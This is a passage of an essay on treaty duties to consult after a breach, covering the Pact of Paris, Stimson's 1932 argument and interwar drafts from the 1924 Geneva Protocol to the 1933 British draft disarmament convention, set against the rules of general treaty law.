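# Duties to Consult After a Breach, Without Automatic Sanctions, in Arms Control and AI Agreements

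## What a duty to consult after a breach requires

A duty to consult is a treaty obligation to meet or exchange explanations when one party claims that another has broken the agreement or is about to break it. Some arms control treaties require the parties to consult but do not oblige them to punish a state that has cheated. Such duties date back to the years around the Pact of Paris, the 1928 treaty that renounced war. Anyone drafting an agreement between states on artificial intelligence must now decide whether to take the same approach.

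The choice exists because international law has no equivalent of a national court that can fine a company and have officials collect the fine. According to Dunworth's (2019) survey of agreements on weapons of mass destruction, *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, no supreme body has the authority to impose sanctions, so states devise separate machinery for each treaty. What follows a breach therefore depends on the treaty's wording and, where the treaty is silent, on the general rules of international law.

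### From suspicion to response

Five steps lie between the first sign of trouble and a penalty.

1. Detection: a party sees something that looks wrong. It may rely on its own satellites and radar, on an international network of sensors, or on inspectors inside the country.
2. Raising it: that party puts its suspicion to the other side. There is now an alleged breach, meaning a claim that nobody has yet established.
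3. Explanation: the accused party answers, with facts or with a different reading of the text.
4. Finding: someone concludes, by a rule that the treaty sets, that a breach occurred and who is responsible.
5. Response: the other parties do something about it, or decide not to.

A duty to consult gives the accuser a channel for raising a suspected breach and obliges the accused to use it to explain. It does not improve either side's ability to detect breaches, by satellite or otherwise, and it does not settle who is right. The two sides may settle the matter if the accused admits the excess and removes it, or if the accuser accepts the explanation, but their agreement is not a finding on whether a breach occurred. They have fulfilled the duty even if they still disagree after consulting.

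How much the duty demands depends on how the clause is drafted. The clause needs a convening rule that fixes who can call a consultation and how many parties must join the request. Without one, the accused party can dispute whether any meeting is due. A deadline and a list of what the accused party must bring also help. If the clause only requires parties to "consult", the accused party can arguably comply by attending the meeting and denying everything.

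*Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019) counts consultations among the underused tools of weapons treaties. It argues that they can build common ground on the facts, clear up minor technical problems and produce technical solutions to more serious disputes, if they have political support. Dunworth describes a wider "ladder" of measures, usually with consultation at the bottom, fact-finding above it, and sanctions or the loss of treaty privileges near the top. Dunworth similarly argues that parties move up the ladder only if they have both institutions and the political will to continue, and that even then they may manage a dispute without resolving it.

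### Consultation and its neighbours

Four other procedures are easy to confuse with consultation, partly because treaties often combine them.

Notification runs one way. A state that must notify has finished once the message arrives, whereas a duty to consult calls for an answer.

Consultation concerns what happened and what the existing terms mean, while negotiation lets the parties trade concessions and write new terms. Consultation can therefore succeed without changing anything, for instance when the accuser learns that it miscounted. In practice, it often turns into negotiation, since the obvious remedy for an ambiguous clause is a clearer one.

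In arbitration, a third party hears both sides and makes a binding decision. Governments have avoided using it for weapons disputes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, parties can take a dispute over the treaty's interpretation or application to the International Court of Justice only by mutual consent, and Dunworth found that none had done so.

Inspection collects facts without relying on the word of the accused. Some treaties allow a challenge inspection, which starts from one party's direct allegation against another. Consultations may come before or after it. A duty to consult does not by itself entitle anyone to enter a factory or a base.

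### Sanctions owed, permitted or left open

Suppose the process does reach a finding. Drafters can then treat penalties in three ways.

A treaty can make sanctions automatic, which means that once a stated trigger occurs, the treaty requires the penalty and no further decision is needed to impose it. The sanctions article of the League of Nations Covenant and the "snapback" of United Nations sanctions on Iran are the best-known attempts at something like this.

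A treaty can permit sanctions without requiring them, by naming measures that the parties may take, perhaps after a vote.

The parties can also leave sanctions open by writing nothing about penalties. Under this arrangement, as under one that permits sanctions, any measure they take is a discretionary response, meaning that they may take it but are not required to.

A treaty without a penalty clause does not rule out sanctions, because general international law still applies and has its own rules on reacting to a breach. Drafters who want to exclude those reactions must do so explicitly. World Trade Organization members did roughly that when they agreed that a member needs authorisation before it retaliates.

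### What general law supplies

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for how treaties begin, operate and end, deals with breach in Article 60. The article applies when there is a material breach, meaning either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow or a violation of a provision essential to achieving the treaty's aim. The definition depends on the importance of the provision, and commentators disagree over whether a small violation of an essential provision is enough.

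In a treaty between two states, a material breach entitles the other party to invoke it as a ground for terminating the treaty or suspending it, in whole or in part. With more parties the options narrow:

- All the other parties can suspend or terminate the treaty by unanimous agreement.
- A party that the breach specially affects can invoke it to suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state.
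- Any other innocent party can invoke it to suspend the treaty for itself, but only if the treaty is of such a character that one party's material breach radically changes the position of every party.

Disarmament seems to fit the last of these well, since each party's restraint usually depends on everyone else's. But Dunworth considers the threshold high and doubts that governments would want to end a multilateral weapons treaty even where the law allowed it.

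A breach does not automatically suspend or terminate a treaty. Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that wants to do either must notify the other parties, name the measure it proposes and give its reasons. It must then wait at least three months. In cases of special urgency the wait can be shorter, but the state must still give notice. If nobody objects, the state may go ahead. If another party objects, as an accused state presumably will, the parties must seek a solution through the peaceful means in Article 33 of the UN Charter, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. After 12 months without a solution, any party to the dispute can start conciliation before a commission, whose report is not binding. The whole process can take up to about 31 months: three for the objection, 12 for the search for a solution, roughly four to appoint the commission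 and 12 for its report. Parties who find that too slow can agree on another procedure, because the Convention leaves a treaty's own provisions on breach and disputes intact.

The law of state responsibility, which covers what a state owes after it breaks any international obligation, offers a quicker route. It allows a wronged state to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the wrongdoer comply again. The practice dates from the 1800s, according to Chatham House, the London policy institute, though the word became common only in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

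Much of the modern law comes from an aviation dispute between the United States and France. French authorities refused to let Pan Am switch to an aircraft of a different size in a third country, and the United States retaliated against French air services. In 1978 an arbitral tribunal ruled the American response lawful. In the award, excerpted in IILJ's *Air Services Case* (2016), the tribunal affirmed the right to take countermeasures, within the limits on armed force. It saw no need to decide whether it matters if a countermeasure affects a different obligation or treaty from the one in dispute.

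The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, built on that award in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under Article 52, before taking countermeasures, a wronged state must call on the other state to comply, give notice of its decision to take them, and offer to negotiate. If it needs to take urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights, it may act before giving notice and offering to negotiate, but the article as worded still requires the call to comply. The Commission's commentary, *Countermeasures*, gives the example of the other state withdrawing its assets from foreign banks before they can be frozen. Even when there is no urgency, the process can be short, because the wronged state may call for compliance and give notice at the same time.

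The measure itself must also aim to bring about compliance rather than to punish, target only the responsible state, and be proportionate to the injury. It should be reversible as far as possible, and it must end once that state complies.

Under the general rules, a state probably does not have to withhold countermeasures while consultations continue. Article 52 bars countermeasures when the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides, and consultations involve no such third party. But a state cannot refuse to consult as a countermeasure, because the Commission's articles require it to keep following any dispute settlement procedure in force between the two states, and a consultation clause plausibly counts as one.

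How far states can use countermeasures in arms control is less settled. The Commission's articles bar states from suspending some obligations as a countermeasure, including humanitarian rules that forbid reprisals. Dunworth sees an argument that a ban on using a weapon such as poison gas belongs in that category. A numerical cap on a stockpile seems to fall outside it.

Finally, a state can always take unfriendly but lawful measures, such as cutting voluntary aid, limiting diplomatic contacts or imposing an embargo that no treaty forbids. Lawyers call this retorsion, and it requires neither a breach nor any procedure.

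A written duty to consult adds to Articles 52 and 65 by requiring the accused state to answer while the breach is still only a suspicion. Article 52 obliges the wronged state to offer negotiations, but it does not oblige the accused state to accept them. Article 65 obliges both sides to look for a solution, but only after one of them has moved to suspend or end the treaty and another has objected.

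### A cap of 100 and a count of 120

Suppose a treaty limits states A and B to 100 missile launchers each and requires them to consult on request. A's satellites show 120 launchers at B's bases.

The next morning there is only an alleged breach, and A's position is similar whatever the treaty provides about sanctions. A may request a consultation, and B must then take part and explain itself. B might explain, for example, that 20 of the launchers are training dummies, or are awaiting dismantling under a rule that excludes them from the count. A may also cancel a ministerial visit or cut aid, since it never promised either. It cannot apply a sanction that the treaty reserves for a finding. If the treaty's trigger is something less than a finding, such as the satellite count itself, A must apply the automatic sanction at once, before it has heard B's explanation. Where the treaty leaves sanctions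 open, A can prepare a countermeasure that same morning by sending its demand for compliance, its notice and its offer to negotiate. It need not wait for a finding, which might never be made.

Now suppose that a finding has gone against B. On the following day A's position depends heavily on the kind of treaty it signed.

| Sanctions under the treaty | A must | A may | A may not |
|---|---|---|---|
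| Owed | Impose the penalty that the treaty names | Go on talking to B while the penalty applies | Waive the penalty or hold it back as a bargaining chip |
| Permitted | Meet any condition for using the listed measures, such as a vote | Choose a listed measure, or do nothing | Claim the treaty's authority for a harsher measure than those on the list |
| Left open | Demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate before a countermeasure; notify B before suspending the treaty | Do nothing, resort to retorsion, or take urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights | Punish B, act out of proportion, or treat the treaty as already over |

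Where the treaty leaves sanctions open, A might announce that it will build 20 extra launchers and scrap them when B returns to 100. That would probably pass as a countermeasure because it concerns the same obligation and the same quantity, and A can undo it. Building 200 would look like punishment or a bid for advantage. Building 20 launchers takes time, so giving notice first would barely delay A, and A would struggle to argue that the matter was too urgent for notice. If A wants to be free of the cap altogether, it can argue that a 20 percent excess over the treaty's central limit is a material breach, but then it faces the three-month wait.

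All of this depends on the count being right. If a treaty has no procedure for finding a breach, A acts on its own judgement and at its own risk. The tribunal in the airline case remarked that each state establishes its legal situation for itself. In a draft of its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) rejected the inference that a mistaken belief in a breach would have justified the American measures. So if A builds 20 real launchers and B's extra ones then turn out to be dummies, A is the party in breach. A therefore has good reason of its own to hear B's explanation first.

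## Whether the Pact of Paris implied a duty to consult

The Pact of Paris, also known as the Kellogg-Briand Pact, has no consultation clause. In 1932 Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, argued that it nevertheless implied consultation. If he meant a legal duty and was right, states could be obliged to consult under a treaty that never mentions consultation, and later drafters could safely leave the clause out. But the Pact's text and Stimson's diplomatic correspondence suggest that it created no such duty. He was predicting that governments would confer, and he wanted the United States to stay free to decide whether to join them.

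### The text and its gaps

The Pact gives nobody a task to perform if a party breaks it. Its two operative articles are one sentence each. In Article 1, the parties condemn the use of war to resolve international quarrels and "renounce it as an instrument of national policy". In Article 2, they agree never to seek to settle any dispute among them except by peaceful means. Article 3 deals with ratification. Under the text in World History Commons' *Kellogg-Briand Pact* (1928), the American government must send the other governments certified copies and telegraph them when it receives a ratification.

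The *Kellogg-Briand Pact* provides for only one consequence of a breach. Under its preamble, a signatory that resorts to war to promote its national interests "should be denied the benefits furnished by this Treaty". Kellogg told the other governments in June 1928 that a party going to war in violation of such a treaty would automatically release the rest from their obligations towards it. They would then be free, but not obliged, to act against the violator. The parties set no rule for deciding whether a breach had occurred, named no place to meet and did not oblige an accused state to explain itself.

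Kellogg wanted a short treaty. France had proposed renouncing only "aggressive" war, but he refused because he thought any attempt to define aggression would weaken the promise. The qualifications appeared in the diplomatic notes instead of the treaty. Kellogg wrote that each nation "alone is competent to decide" whether circumstances require war in self-defence. Britain reserved its freedom of action in certain regions vital to its safety, without naming them.

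### Stimson's case for implied consultation

Stimson spoke on 8 August 1932 to the Council on Foreign Relations, a private association. By then 62 nations had joined the Pact and Japan had occupied Manchuria. His speech opens *Dokumente zur Anwendung des Kelloggpaktes, insbesondere im chinesisch-japanischen Streitfall*, a German collection of documents on how governments applied the treaty. The argument has four steps:

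1. The Pact made war illegal among its signatories, so a war between any two of them is now the legal concern of all. Under the older law, an outside state that so much as expressed an opinion on a war risked committing a hostile act.
2. The parties provided no sanction of force. The Pact rests on public opinion, which Stimson thought could become one of the most potent sanctions in the world.
3. Opinion carries weight when many governments express it together, and they cannot do that without discussing it.
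4. Consultation therefore "becomes inevitable" whenever someone threatens to violate the Pact.

As proof, he cited the consultations over Manchuria the previous winter, which had involved practically all nations. He also noted that both American parties had just endorsed the principle of consultation in their platforms. He told some supporters of the Pact who wanted a formal consultation clause that they need not worry.

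Some Europeans took the speech as a legal commitment. The German lawyer Asche Graf von Mandelsloh (1933), in *Die Auslegung des Kelloggpaktes durch den amerikanischen Staatssekretär Stimson*, wrote that Stimson had expressly conceded an obligation to consult. He found this all the more notable because American opinion had strongly opposed one.

Stimson's wording supports something weaker than a duty to consult. When he called consultation "inevitable", he was predicting that it would take place as long as the signatories supported the policy Washington had been following. He also praised that policy for preserving America's independence of judgement and flexibility of action, which presumably included the freedom to decline consultations.

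### Testing the steps

The claim that every signatory has a legal interest in every war is the best supported of the four. Some critics had described the Pact as a set of separate declarations, each of which only the state that made it could interpret. Stimson rejected this reading, as did the American international lawyer Quincy Wright in *The Meaning of the Pact of Paris* (1933). Wright cited the eighteenth-century jurist Vattel, who held that no party to a treaty may interpret it as it pleases. In Wright's view, a state's claim to a right is valid internationally only to the extent that the state establishes it through an appropriate international procedure.

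Edwin Borchard's *Renunciation of War* (1928) attacked the Pact five days before it was signed. It listed the wars the Pact still allowed: self-defence as each state judged it, wars under the League Covenant, wars under the Locarno treaties and French alliances, and wars in regions Britain had exempted without naming. Borchard could hardly think of a war in the previous century that would not fit one of these exceptions. In his account the parties had approved specific wars, so an outbreak of fighting need not be a breach, as Stimson would assume it was four years later.

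That objection weakens the Pact's standard of conduct more than it weakens the case for consultation. If a state claims an exception that others doubt, they have good reason to ask for an explanation. Borchard also complained that the United States would be bound by League decisions about aggressors without taking part in them. Joining the discussions would have met part of this complaint, but he asked for something firmer, either full League membership or a duty to arbitrate or conciliate at either party's request.

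The harder problem is who judges a plea of self-defence. Later in August 1932 Japan's foreign minister, Uchida, told his parliament that the Pact let each state take whatever measures it considered necessary to defend itself, even outside its own territory. Von Mandelsloh pointed out that if this were so, no attack could be judged legally, since every state would claim to be defending itself. He noticed that Stimson had dropped Kellogg's phrase about each nation alone deciding, and he was sure the omission was deliberate. Stimson said instead that a state disguising imperial policy as defence would soon be unmasked.

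Wright also disputed the idea that Kellogg had made each state the final judge. He cited the British jurist Brierly, who found it inconceivable that Kellogg would let a state call its war defensive "in defiance of patent facts". Wright observed that when Japan quoted Kellogg's note in its own support, it left out his remark that the world would applaud a nation with a good case. The fairer reading of Kellogg seems to be that a state decides for itself whether to fight and others may then judge it. But the right to judge a state does not by itself entitle others to an answer from it. Von Mandelsloh added that public opinion is not a legal verdict and that Stimson had named no body to give one.

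The step from opinion to discussion makes practical sense. Governments can protest separately, as Stimson had done in January 1932, but he admitted that an American protest alone might mean little to an aggressor, and that it gained force when other nations joined it.

A duty to consult does not follow from the Pact. States that choose to act together will have to talk, but nothing in the Pact obliges them to act together. According to Hansard's *HL Deb 20 February 1935 vol 95 cc1007-46* (1935), Lord Howard of Penrith, who had been Britain's ambassador in Washington in 1928, told the House of Lords that each signatory was responsible only for itself and had no obligation to act against a violator. If a government does not have to take a position on a breach, it has no duty to attend a meeting where others work out theirs.

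The drafting history also counts against an implied duty. Governments knew how to write a consultation clause, because they had written one in the Nine-Power Treaty of 1922, which protected China's independence and equal access to its trade. Under Article VII, the powers concerned promised full and frank communication whenever one of them thought a situation called for applying the treaty. According to von Mandelsloh, Stimson and the French ambassador had discussed adding an express clause to the Pact of Paris, and delegates took up the idea again at the London naval conference. They would hardly have discussed a new clause if they had believed the Pact already required consultation.

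Even if Stimson's argument worked, it would establish a different duty from the one described in the previous section. He envisioned the other signatories conferring among themselves so that they could condemn a violator together. The accused state would not need to attend or explain anything.

### The cable of 29 June

Six weeks before the speech, Stimson cabled instructions to the American delegates at the disarmament conference in Geneva. The French were asking for security before they reduced their forces, and the delegates wanted to know what they could offer. In the cable, which the State Department published as *The Secretary of State to the Acting Chairman of the American Delegation* (1932), Stimson ruled out encouraging France to sign a disarmament treaty "in reliance upon any form of agreement for consultation".

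Stimson compared the position to London in 1930. There too the French had refused to disarm without more security, which they really wanted from Britain. Britain had declined to provide it, and someone had suggested an agreement to consult instead. Stimson had opposed that then and still did, because the two sides might understand the agreement differently. France might disarm in the belief that consultation meant help, and then learn in a crisis that it meant only discussion. The cable is Stimson's own later account of the London refusal, so it is better evidence of his thinking in 1932 than of all the American delegation's reasons in 1930.

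He thought the only safe course was for the United States to "retain entire control over its own readiness to consult". If it ever gave an assurance, it should give it in a unilateral statement, which it could interpret and attach conditions to. He also worried that opponents could misrepresent any new foreign commitment in the coming presidential election, and that the Senate might refuse to ratify a disarmament treaty.

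The cable and the speech are more consistent than they look. In August Stimson issued more or less the kind of unilateral statement he had described in June. An implied practice of consultation has no convening rule and no deadline, so no other government could have held him to a date or an agenda. In June he had objected to France giving up arms in return for a promise, whereas the speech concerned organising world opinion and did not offer consultation in exchange for anyone's weapons. The politics had also eased a little now that both parties had endorsed consultation, although in June he had doubted that a platform would be enough protection.

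Stimson had worded his speech carefully, but he did not avoid the danger he had identified. On 12 August, four days after the speech, the French prime minister, Édouard Herriot, welcomed it. In the passage that von Mandelsloh quotes, Herriot said that Stimson had not feared to commit the entire American people to recognising "such an obligation".

### Russia and China, 1929

The Pact took effect on 24 July 1929. That same summer, fighting threatened to break out in northern Manchuria between two of its signatories, Russia and China. The United States communicated with Britain, Japan, France, Italy and Germany, and both disputants received a formal reminder of their obligations. In the autumn Russian forces crossed the border. The United States then wrote to all the signatories and suggested that each urge a peaceful solution.

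The consultation consisted of diplomatic notes. By Stimson's count, 37 nations joined the American action or approved of it. Wright counts 31 parties that acted, and the difference may come from governments that expressed approval without sending anything. They agreed only on an appeal to the two sides.

The two sides restored the previous position, and the Russian troops, who had gone nearly a hundred miles into China, withdrew. Stimson presented this as a success for the Pact. The settlement came after the notes, but his account does not show that the notes caused it. Even without the notes, China had a strong reason to settle because Russian troops were deep inside its territory, and Russia could leave once it had the terms it wanted.

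### Manchuria, 1931 to 1933

When Japanese and Chinese forces began fighting in Manchuria in September 1931, the Council of the League of Nations was in session. It invited the United States, which had never joined the League, to confer on how the Pact applied. Washington sent a representative to sit with the Council only for that purpose. Von Mandelsloh thought this arrangement was practical because many states belonged to both the Pact and the League, and it spared them a separate consultation alongside the League's conciliation.

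Stimson was careful about how far this cooperation went. In a message for the League's secretary-general, he urged the League to use all the pressure and authority it had (Stimson, 1931, *The Secretary of State to the Consul at Geneva (Gilbert)*). He said the United States would act independently through its own diplomats and try to reinforce the League's efforts, and would bring up the Pact if and when that seemed advisable.

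France, Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain, Norway and the United States then reminded China and Japan of their obligations. The fighting continued, and at the start of January 1932 Japanese operations around Chinchow destroyed the last Chinese administration in southern Manchuria.

On 7 January Stimson sent both sides the same note, stating that the United States would not recognise any treaty or situation that impaired its own rights in China, nor any "brought about by means contrary to" the Pact of Paris. This policy of non-recognition became known as the Stimson doctrine. It does not return territory, but a conqueror's title remains in dispute as long as other states refuse to accept it. In February Stimson told the chairman of the Senate foreign relations committee that if other governments did the same, they would prevent such gains from becoming legal and China would eventually recover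 its rights.

Other countries were slow to follow the United States. Britain did not send a similar note, on the ground that Japan had already promised to keep Manchuria open to trade. Japan replied to the American note politely but conceded nothing. It thanked the United States for its support and said that whether improper means always invalidate the result was an academic question, since Japan did not intend to use such means.

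Support came through the League. On 16 February the twelve Council members other than China and Japan appealed to Japan to show restraint, and added that no one should recognise changes made in disregard of the Covenant's guarantee of territory. On 11 March the League Assembly declared that members were bound not to recognise anything brought about in violation of the Covenant or the Pact. Fifty nations attended and, by Stimson's account, only Japan abstained.

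The two versions of non-recognition differ in law. Von Mandelsloh concluded that Stimson regarded it as a matter for each government's discretion, while the Council and the Assembly described it as an obligation, relying on the Covenant as well as the Pact. Non-recognition was therefore discretionary for the United States and closer to required for League members, although it placed little burden on them. Nineteen American states adopted the same policy in August 1932 towards Bolivia and Paraguay, which were fighting over the Chaco region. Wright noted that the Pact did not strictly bind both sides, because Bolivia had not deposited its ratification.

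Japan explained its actions at length but did not concede that it had to. In its reply of 23 February, it told the Council that no treaty on peaceful settlement ruled out self-defence, and that it could judge the facts better than distant powers. Later, answering the League's commission of enquiry, it claimed that only the state concerned could decide on self-defence. It still argued that its actions had been necessary, saying that Chinese soldiers had attacked on the night of 18 September 1931 and that its outnumbered troops had carried out a plan prepared for such an attack. According to Wright, the commission was not convinced that the attack had taken place.

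There was plenty of consultation, and Japan did supply an explanation, but neither got Japan to leave Manchuria. In September 1932 Japan formally recognised Manchukuo, the state it had set up there. According to the chronology in *Events Leading Up to World War II*, the Assembly unanimously declared Japan the aggressor on 24 February 1933 and recommended that nobody recognise Manchukuo. The Japanese delegation walked out, and Japan gave notice on 27 March that it would leave the League.

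### Leticia, 1933

The dispute over Leticia ended better. Peruvians had seized this Colombian settlement on the upper Amazon in September 1932, and Colombia took the matter to the League Council on 2 January 1933. Colombia also asked for American help, and on 25 January Stimson sent Peru a note about its obligations under the Pact. Two days later he gave the League a copy to show that the United States would welcome its involvement and to keep two sets of mediators from working against each other.

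The League handled most of the diplomacy from then on. A committee of three Council members proposed in late February that a League commission take charge of the area, and Stimson urged both sides to accept. When that failed, a League report of 17 March recommended that Peru evacuate Leticia completely and stop supporting the occupiers. The Council set up an advisory committee, on which the Americans agreed to cooperate, and within days it was seeking an arms embargo against Peru.

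Fighting resumed on 26 March, and both countries accepted the committee's recommendations on 25 May. The consultation produced a definite plan, a body ready to administer the territory and a prospect of material pressure, none of which the Pact provided. The American note probably helped to bring the United States and the League together. It is much harder to credit the Pact with the settlement, because two months of fighting, pressure and League diplomacy came between the failure of the first proposal and Peru's acceptance.

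### The Budapest Articles

In September 1934 the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, tried to work out what the Pact meant. Its sessions took place in Budapest on 7 and 8 September, according to the chairman's comment, *The Budapest Resolutions of 1934 on the Briand-Kellogg Pact of Paris* (1935). The chairman was Manley Hudson, a professor at Harvard. The members adopted seven articles of interpretation:

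- A signatory cannot free itself from the Pact by denouncing or ignoring it.
- Threatening to use armed force to settle a dispute violates the Pact.
- So does helping a violator.
- If one signatory attacks another, the rest may deny the attacker the rights of a belligerent, drop their neutral duties towards it, supply the victim with money or arms, or fight on the victim's side.
- Signatories may not recognise in law any gains that a violator has made in fact.
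- A violator must pay compensation for the damage that it causes to other signatories or their nationals.
- Humanitarian obligations in general treaties remain in force.

None of the articles mentions consultation. The lawyers set out what each state could do after a violation and did not require it to consult anyone first. Some of them wanted "must" instead of "may" in the article on helping the victim, but the article kept "may".

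The articles were not binding, and even as expert opinion they were open to dispute. In the House of Lords debate reported in Hansard, Lord Askwith called them unanimous but thought they went too far. Lord Iddesleigh questioned the unanimity, saying that members had adopted the text together only after moving amendments and losing the votes on them. He also cited Professor Reut-Nicolussi, a participant who had objected that the later articles were sanctions, not interpretations, and that the treaty contained no sanctions. Lord Howard defended the article on helping the victim as consistent with what Kellogg had told the other governments in 1928. That seems right, since states released from their promise towards a violator need no further permission to act. The articles on threats and compensation have a much weaker basis in the Pact's text.

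The Lord Chancellor, Viscount Sankey, answered for the British government. He welcomed the lawyers' work but stressed that the conference was "purely private and unofficial", and he declined to endorse any article. He said that an interpretation of the Pact needed a measure of general agreement among governments to have any validity.

On consultation, Sankey pointed to the draft disarmament convention, in which Britain had since proposed an express procedure for a breach or threatened breach of the Pact. He listed the machinery of consultation among the questions that governments might "ultimately" discuss and decide. Two and a half years after Stimson had called consultation inevitable, the British government evidently did not think the Pact had settled the matter.

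## Drafts and treaties with a written duty to consult, 1924 to 1936

The draft disarmament convention that Sankey cited in 1935 would have required its parties to meet whenever a state broke or threatened to break the Pact of Paris. The Pact itself had no such clause. Britain had submitted the draft to the disarmament conference in Geneva on 16 March 1933.

Drafters had disagreed since 1924 about what should happen after such a meeting. The Geneva Protocol of that year made sanctions compulsory once the League had identified an aggressor. A group of Americans proposed instead that each state decide for itself whether to cut off trade or use force. The British draft provided for a conference to name the responsible party and included no penalty.

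### The Geneva Protocol: sanctions owed

The League Assembly unanimously recommended the Protocol in October 1924. The official report on it, *Arbitration, Security and Reduction of Armaments* (Politis and Benes 1924), explained why the drafters thought sanctions indispensable. States would not reduce their armies unless others promised to help them if they were attacked. The states making that promise wanted to be sure that any state they helped had tried to settle the quarrel peacefully, so the Protocol made arbitration compulsory. The drafters concluded that every award needed a sanction behind it, because governments would go back to relying on force if a state could ignore an award without consequence.

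Miller (1925), in *The Geneva Protocol*, reprints the text. The procedure has four stages:

1. During a dispute, neither side may mobilise or increase its armaments. If one of them complains that the other has done so, the League Council can send investigators. If they confirm the complaint, the Council must first call on the offender to stop, and declares it guilty of a violation only if it does not.
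2. If fighting breaks out, a state is presumed to be the aggressor if it refused peaceful settlement, ignored an award or a unanimous Council recommendation, or broke the Council's provisional measures. Only a unanimous Council can decide otherwise.
3. If these tests do not identify the aggressor and the Council cannot do so at once, it must order an armistice. Any state that refuses the armistice or violates it becomes the aggressor.
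4. The Council must then call on the signatories to apply sanctions, and their obligation to do so takes effect immediately.

The drafters wanted to avoid a long argument about guilt, and it is much easier to see whether a state has refused arbitration or rejected an armistice than whether it acted in self-defence. They also reversed the usual effect of a unanimity rule, which lets one dissenting government prevent a condemnation. Under the Protocol, one dissenter on the Council could prevent an acquittal. There was little room for consultation at that point, although the accused had a chance to correct a lesser violation at the first stage.

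Even these sanctions were less automatic than they look, because each signatory had to cooperate only as far as its geographical position and armaments allowed. Every signatory would have had to help against an aggressor, but each could have disputed how much help it owed. The British delegates' report, which Miller also reprints, records that Denmark dropped its own amendment once the wording about geography and armaments was added.

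The Protocol never came into force. It needed ratification by at least 13 League members, including three of Britain, France, Italy and Japan. A disarmament conference then had to adopt a plan for reducing armaments. When Miller wrote, 16 states had signed and only Czechoslovakia had ratified. In September 1925 the Assembly passed a resolution that noted the missing ratifications and asked the Council to prepare for a disarmament conference. That resolution opens the Preparatory Commission's report in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents, Volume I* (1932).

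### The American plan: sanctions permitted

Miller helped write the American plan, along with General Tasker Bliss and Professor James Shotwell. They circulated a first version to Council members in June 1924 and released a revised one in Geneva on 29 August, a few weeks before the Assembly adopted the Protocol.

Their draft declaration lets the Permanent Court of International Justice, which the League had set up in The Hague, decide whether a signatory has waged aggressive war or committed an act of aggression. Any other signatory can bring the complaint. The accused then has four days from notification to accept the Court's jurisdiction, and if it does not, it counts as an aggressor. It therefore cannot avoid a finding by staying silent, as it could if the clause only invited it to talk.

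Once a state has been judged an aggressor, the consequences differ in how far they bind the others:

- The aggressor's commercial, financial and property interests lose all legal protection in the other signatories' territory and on the high seas. The aggressor must also pay for the damage it has caused them.
- Each signatory may cut off trade and personal dealings with the aggressor as it thinks proper, and the signatories "may also consult together in this regard".
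- On the use of force, each signatory follows its own interests and obligations.

The plan permits an embargo or military action but does not require either. But the loss of legal protection is close to an automatic sanction, because it follows from the judgment without any further decision. Even a government that preferred to stay out would presumably have had to let its courts turn away the aggressor's shipowners and banks.

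Consultation is optional in the declaration and comes only after the judgment, when the signatories are considering economic measures. The plan's one firm duty to consult is in a companion resolution on regional defence agreements. States in such an agreement could promise each other automatic help in the cases it covered. If they faced some other aggression, or the danger of one, they had to consult each other before acting, and to inform the Council. This duty applies among allies deciding how to respond, and it gives the accused state no opportunity to explain itself.

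The plan's main advantage is that no government can veto the finding. However, the Court has to establish who started a war while the war is going on, probably with each side controlling much of the evidence. The Court could indicate provisional measures in the meantime, but the plan gives it no means of enforcing them.

### The British draft on breaches of the Pact

The British government moved the finding of a breach from the League Council and the Court to a conference of governments. Articles 1 to 6 of the League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1933), which form its security part, deal with the Pact of Paris and apply among parties to the convention that are also parties to the Pact.

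Article 2 states that a war in breach of the Pact concerns every party and breaks an obligation owed to each of them. Stimson had argued much the same the year before, but Article 2 would have made it treaty law. This matters after a conference, because a state has a much better claim to react to a breach when the obligation was owed to it.

Under Article 3, a conference must meet "at once" after a breach or threatened breach if any five parties request it, provided that at least one of them is a great power named in Article 4. They can send the request to the League's Secretary-General, who must then arrange the conference. The victim can be one of the five, but small states cannot call a conference unless one of the named powers joins them, however many of them ask.

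Article 4 names seven powers: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union. A conclusion is valid only if all seven and a majority of the other participating governments agree. Parties to the dispute do not count in either group.

Suppose 20 governments attend, seven of them named and 13 not, and that one state from each group is in the dispute.

| | Attending | In the dispute | Left to decide | Must agree |
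|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named powers | 7 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Other governments | 13 | 1 | 12 | 7 |
| Total | 20 | 2 | 18 | 13 |

Thirteen of the 18 votes are enough, but only if they include all six of the remaining named powers. If one named power withholds its agreement, the conference reaches no valid conclusion even with 17 governments in favour. Six of the smaller states can also prevent a conclusion, since a six-to-six split is not a majority. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against, because the article requires agreement, not just the absence of objections.

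The rule would have worked fairly well against an accused great power acting alone. In a dispute like the one over Manchuria, Japan could not have voted on its own guilt, but one sympathiser among the other six would have been enough to protect it. The draft also leaves "parties to the dispute" undefined. A named power that openly joined the fighting would presumably lose its vote, but one that discreetly supplied the attacker might keep it.

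Under Article 5, if there is only a threat, the conference tries to agree on steps the parties "could" take. If it finds a breach, it determines who is responsible. It does not have to recommend a response, and the parties do not have to make one.

Two other articles give the British draft more substance. Article 6 refers to regional agreements, which the drafters meant to annex, under which some parties would coordinate their action after a decision. Article 90 leaves the League Covenant intact, so League members kept whatever sanctions duties they already had. The draft therefore left the response to a breach open mainly for states outside the League, above all the United States.

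### The British draft on breaches of the arms limits

The draft uses a different procedure and a different body, the Permanent Disarmament Commission, for the limits on troops, guns and aircraft. Every party has one representative on the commission.

Suppose again that there are 20 parties, and A accuses B of having 240 military aircraft when it is allowed 200. Under Article 77, A can complain to the Commission if it thinks B has infringed the convention or threatens to. The Commission then invites B to supply all useful explanations, investigates, and writes a reasoned report as soon as possible.

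If A criticises B, B can ask for an investigation on its own territory under Article 72. The Commission must meet at once to arrange the investigation and must limit it to the matters A criticised. This lets a state that has done nothing wrong clear itself without opening all its bases to its rivals. If B does not ask for an investigation, other states will have reason to suspect that A's criticism is correct.

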